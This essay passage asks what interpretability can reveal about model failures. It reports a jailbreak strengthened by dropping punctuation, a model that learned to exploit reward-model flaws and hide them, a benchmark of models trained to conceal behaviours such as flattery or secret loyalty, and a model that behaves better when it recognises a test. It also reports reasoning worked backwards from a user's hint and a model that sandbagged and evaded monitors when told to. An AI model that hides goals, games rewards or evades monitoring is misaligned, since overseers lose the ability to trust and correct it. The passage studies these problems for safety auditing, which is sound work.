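Knowing a mechanism sometimes helps researchers predict a model's behavior in unexpected places. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in the reference list of a scientific article, where the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of a journal. The journal's numbering implied a starting point of 1959, so the year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone testing the model on a list of sums would have had no reason to check journal citations.

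In another case, the researchers gave the model a jailbreak that hid a dangerous word in the first letters of other words. The model began to comply but refused when it started its next sentence. The graph linked the refusal to features that respond to the start of a new sentence, so the researchers predicted that the jailbreak would work better if the model didn't use punctuation. When they told it not to, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. This supports the view that knowing a mechanism can suggest which untested conditions are dangerous. However, much of the refusal mechanism ran through attention and didn't appear in the graph.

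### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They selected the published examples from the successes.

A quarter is therefore not the share of the model that anyone understands. It is also probably too high for a patrol report, because graphs grow with the length of the prompt and a report is much longer than a sum. Each graph explains one token, and when the method works, a trained researcher usually needs one or two hours to see the overall picture. If the intelligence staff wanted an account of every token in a 400-token summary, which is about 300 words, it would take at least

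$$400\times1\text{ hour}=400\text{ hours}$$

In practice an engineer would trace only the wrong word, and automation may make this much faster. But the staff produce 2,000 summaries a day, so tracing can't replace reading the reports.

### A hidden goal and how to find one

Marks and co-authors built a more worrying test case than addition for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers, and the first model may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the experiment's training text described supposed flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these flaws and to keep quiet about them. It then began to exploit others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had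 acquired a general aim of getting high scores.

Lindsey and colleagues looked inside this model and found a feature for the described flaws. It was active on all 100 short questions and statements formatted as conversations with an assistant, but on only one of them without that format. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When the researchers suppressed this feature and related ones, the probability that the model would start such a verse fell from about 48 to 12 per cent. When asked about soup, however, the model recommended chocolate mostly through other features. It had apparently also learned that habit separately, so tracing only the general aim would have missed part of the cause.

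The experiment shows how a hidden goal can affect behavior. It is weaker evidence that people could discover an unknown goal, because Lindsey and colleagues knew what to look for. The network they used to identify features had also been trained on the text describing the flaws.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested discovery directly, though with an AI agent as the investigator. They trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They made four versions of each, or 56 models, using two ways of teaching the behavior and two ways of training the model not to confess it. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses at the behavior. Its success depended on which tools it had besides ordinary conversation:

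| Additional tool | Runs in which the agent found the behavior |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied passages for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model must use for its answer | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's internals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or alter its internals helped with one group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had undergone the milder training against confessing. In that group, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. Internal tools made almost no difference with models that had learned from example conversations.

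Sheshadri and colleagues mention earlier evidence that simple internal methods can expose the documents used to train such models. Part of the tools' success may come from traces of the training material rather than from insight into how the model produces its behavior. A developer who has the training data could search it directly. A real model that acquired a bad tendency without training on any description of it would have no such traces.

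The experiment may understate what the tools can do for a more capable user, such as a skilled engineer. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and sometimes failed to use a tool, to tell signal from noise, or to turn good evidence into a guess. But tools that only a few experts can use are a weak basis for a duty that many organisations have to meet.

### Predicting behavior from internal evidence

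The experiments on human overseers never compared knowledge of a system's failures with knowledge of its workings in new conditions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, made a similar comparison with AI agents instead of people. They started from odd behavior in ordinary use. For example, Gemma, an open model from Google, misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused the error.

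They collected thousands of such experiments. They then showed a predicting agent the original conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked for the probability that the change would alter the behavior. Some agents could read the target model's internal activity with one of three tools, including one that describes it in plain English. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for two target models and for predicting agents from three companies.

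The tools' output sometimes revealed a relevant fact missing from the conversation, but about as often it left out the important factor or misled the agent. It usually included both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behavior, but rarely connected them. The plain-English tool's output included the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the changes that altered behavior.

This is the strongest evidence so far against the claim that looking inside a model helps people foresee its failures. One important limit is that the agents could read the internals but not alter them, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. They therefore couldn't use the interventions that made the Dallas example convincing.

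Karvonen and colleagues explained model behaviors by changing prompts and counting the results. Their explanations give the working principle behind each behavior for about one or two dollars. An army that wants to know why its model misreads certain radio transcripts could already use this method without access to the model's internals.

### Whether good behavior depends on recognising a test

Internal methods have a more practical use in dealing with evaluation awareness. Researchers first identify an internal pattern that seems to represent "this is a test". They then suppress the pattern while the model takes the test, and compare its behavior with and without it. If $M$ means that the model misbehaves, they measure

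$$\Delta=P(M\mid\text{pattern suppressed})-P(M\mid\text{model unaltered})$$

If $\Delta$ is large, the unaltered model's good behavior may have depended on recognising the test.

In 2025, Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of concepts such as "fake or suspicious content", according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. These representations had grown stronger during training, and they were active when testers gave the model emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

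Anthropic repeated the check on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's finding that suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic offered two readings. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real conditions than its tests suggested, or it may use the same suspicion to recognise real attempts at misuse, in which case it would behave just as well outside the tests.

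The second reading is plausible, since a model that can't represent "suspicious content" should be easier to fool anywhere. Researchers could test it by checking whether the pattern is also active on records of real misuse. If it is, the test results are more trustworthy than $\Delta$ suggests.

A small $\Delta$ isn't conclusive either, because the suppression may not have worked. The review reports that the suppression made Opus 4.6 write less about being tested but may have had little effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, although evaluation awareness had so far affected behavior only modestly.

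These checks help anyone deciding how far to trust a clean test record. They require much less than a full account of a computation, because researchers need only find one pattern, alter it and count what happens. But they don't show how the model computes its response after detecting a test.

### What a model writes about itself

An officer who wants to know why the model left a sentence out of a summary could ask it. The answer might be right, but the addition example shows why she shouldn't assume it describes how the model produced the summary. The model produces an explanation of itself the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in ordinary training forces that explanation to match the earlier computation.

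A chain of thought is better evidence, because the model writes it before the answer and can use it as working notes. Lindsey and colleagues found both honest and misleading examples. Asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote out steps that matched its computation. In another problem, it had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, and a user had suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this number by working backwards from 4 and 5.

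To confirm this, the researchers changed the suggested answer, and the written reasoning changed to match it. A tester could run the same check without looking at the model's internals. The graph showed directly where the 0.8 came from, but it didn't show why the model used the hint.

A chain of thought can also be incomplete, and *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that people who monitor it will miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 doesn't always mention that it recognises a test, and its reasoning text is denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

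OpenAI reported a similar problem when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because it can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides coded messages in innocent-looking text, and judged it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The company concluded that developers need ways to audit models besides reading the chain of thought.

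The evasion results mostly show what Astra can do when told to evade, not what it tends to do. But they still weaken its chain of thought as evidence. A monitor who finds a plan for sabotage there learns something important, but if she finds none, she learns less than she would with Sol.

Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) describes safety experts' alarm at reports that Astra uses "looped" layers, which a model can run through several times before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting and extending the technique. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping chains of thought readable. OpenAI researchers had already called chain-of-thought monitoring "fragile" in a 2025 paper, according to Gizmodo.

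One response is to read concepts that a model could put into words but hasn't. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool for this, the Jacobian lens. According to Bownds (*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026), the tool measures how strongly an internal pattern tends to affect the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. Researchers can use it to identify the concepts that the model is ready to express. Gurnee and colleagues compare these concepts to the small part of human mental activity that people can report and reason with.

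If the tool is reliable, it could reveal a model's suspicion that it is being tested, even when the model doesn't write it down. But by the same comparison, most of a model's processing lies outside this set. The two-part method for adding 36 and 59 may also lie outside it, since the model couldn't describe that method when asked.

Developers can also train models to predict their own behavior better. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter their own earlier answer. The models improved, including on types of prompt that differed from the training examples. The researchers don't claim that the models do this by inspecting their own internals. Self-explanations of this kind are best judged like any other forecast, by how often they are right.

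### Reliable diagnosis or partial tools

Amodei hopes that developers will one day be able to look inside a model and establish what dangerous knowledge it has. Lindsey and colleagues are also optimistic about audits for deception and hidden goals, and regard their current results as a lower bound on how useful such methods can become. Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), written in a personal capacity, he doubts that current research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He still thinks interpretability is worth investing in as one of several defences.

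His team has accordingly moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards specific safety problems on which it can measure progress, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simply steering the model's internals worked better than complex methods.

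The two sides disagree less about the present than about what will become possible. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important computations, and that a search that finds nothing should only slightly lower anyone's estimate that a model is dangerous. Let $d$ be the chance that an internal search finds a dangerous mechanism if there is one, and assume no false alarms. Then a clean search changes the odds that the model is dangerous as follows:

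$$\text{new odds}=(1-d)\times\text{old odds}$$

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. If $d$ is 25 per cent (an invented figure), a clean search lowers that chance to about 7.7 per cent. If $d$ is 95 per cent, it falls to about 0.6 per cent. Optimists expect $d$ to get that high for the problems that matter, but Nanda doubts that any current approach will be highly reliable with superintelligent systems.

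A partial tool can still be valuable if it fails in different cases from the other defences. If behavioral tests miss 20 per cent of dangerous models, internal checks miss 75 per cent, and their failures are independent, then 15 per cent of dangerous models get past both. The internal checks add nothing if they catch only models that the tests also catch.

Nanda's position fits the evidence from 2026 better. Tools that examine a model's internals performed worse than well-designed questioning in AuditBench, and in a second experiment they did not help predict the effect of changing prompts. The optimists can reply that the methods are new and that both experiments used AI agents to interpret the results. They have good reason to keep working, but a regulator would be unwise to write a rule that assumes they will succeed.

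Researchers can show that a model contains a dangerous mechanism by finding one, but to show that it contains none, they would have to account for nearly everything the model might do. That would be difficult even with much better tools, and explaining a quarter of selected prompts falls far short of it.

### What developers, testers and operators can use

Developers get the most from today's methods. Suppose the army's model omits a warning about a mined road from a summary. An engineer might find that features for "end of message" suppressed everything after the radio operator's sign-off, and confirm this by switching those features off. She would then know to test other reports in which something important follows the sign-off. The argument from repair requires this kind of diagnosis, which is possible for some failures. For most, she would have to change the prompt and watch what happens.

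A tester who doesn't work for the developer may be unable to trace features, because that requires access to the model's internals. If the developer grants access, she can check whether suppressing signs of evaluation awareness changes her results, and follow up suspicious findings. She should give much more weight to finding a problem than to finding none. Without access, she can still run the kind of experiment that exposed Gemma's confusion about names.

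Operators can learn almost nothing directly about how a model computes. An officer who reads its summaries has no time for attribution graphs, and she can't treat the model's account of its reasoning as a description of what it computed. If the model writes that it left out a sentence because the same warning appeared in an earlier report, she can look for that report. Finding the warning there would verify the stated justification, but it wouldn't show what caused the omission. The same is true for the doctor who checks the stated reasons for an extra ultrasound.

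To show that someone can meet a mechanistic duty for a frontier model, researchers could adapt the vehicle classifier trial, in which only half the engineers see an analysis of the internals. Both halves would need the same time and money, and would have to write down their predictions before anyone tried the model on ordinary tasks that neither half had chosen. If the engineers with the analysis were clearly better at predicting serious failures, the trial would show that knowledge of the computation was useful.

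The engineers would also have to show how often their method misses a problem. Independent examiners could give them models with hidden faults, mixed with sound ones so that false alarms count against them. If the engineers found the fault in all of 59 independently made models, the examiners could be 95 per cent confident that the method finds at least 95 per cent of such faults, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 clean summaries:

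$$0.95^{59}\approx0.048$$

AuditBench has nearly enough models, but its 56 models contain only 14 different behaviors, so they provide fewer than 56 independent trials. The faults would also have to resemble those that arise in ordinary training, which nobody has planted and which may leave no convenient documents.
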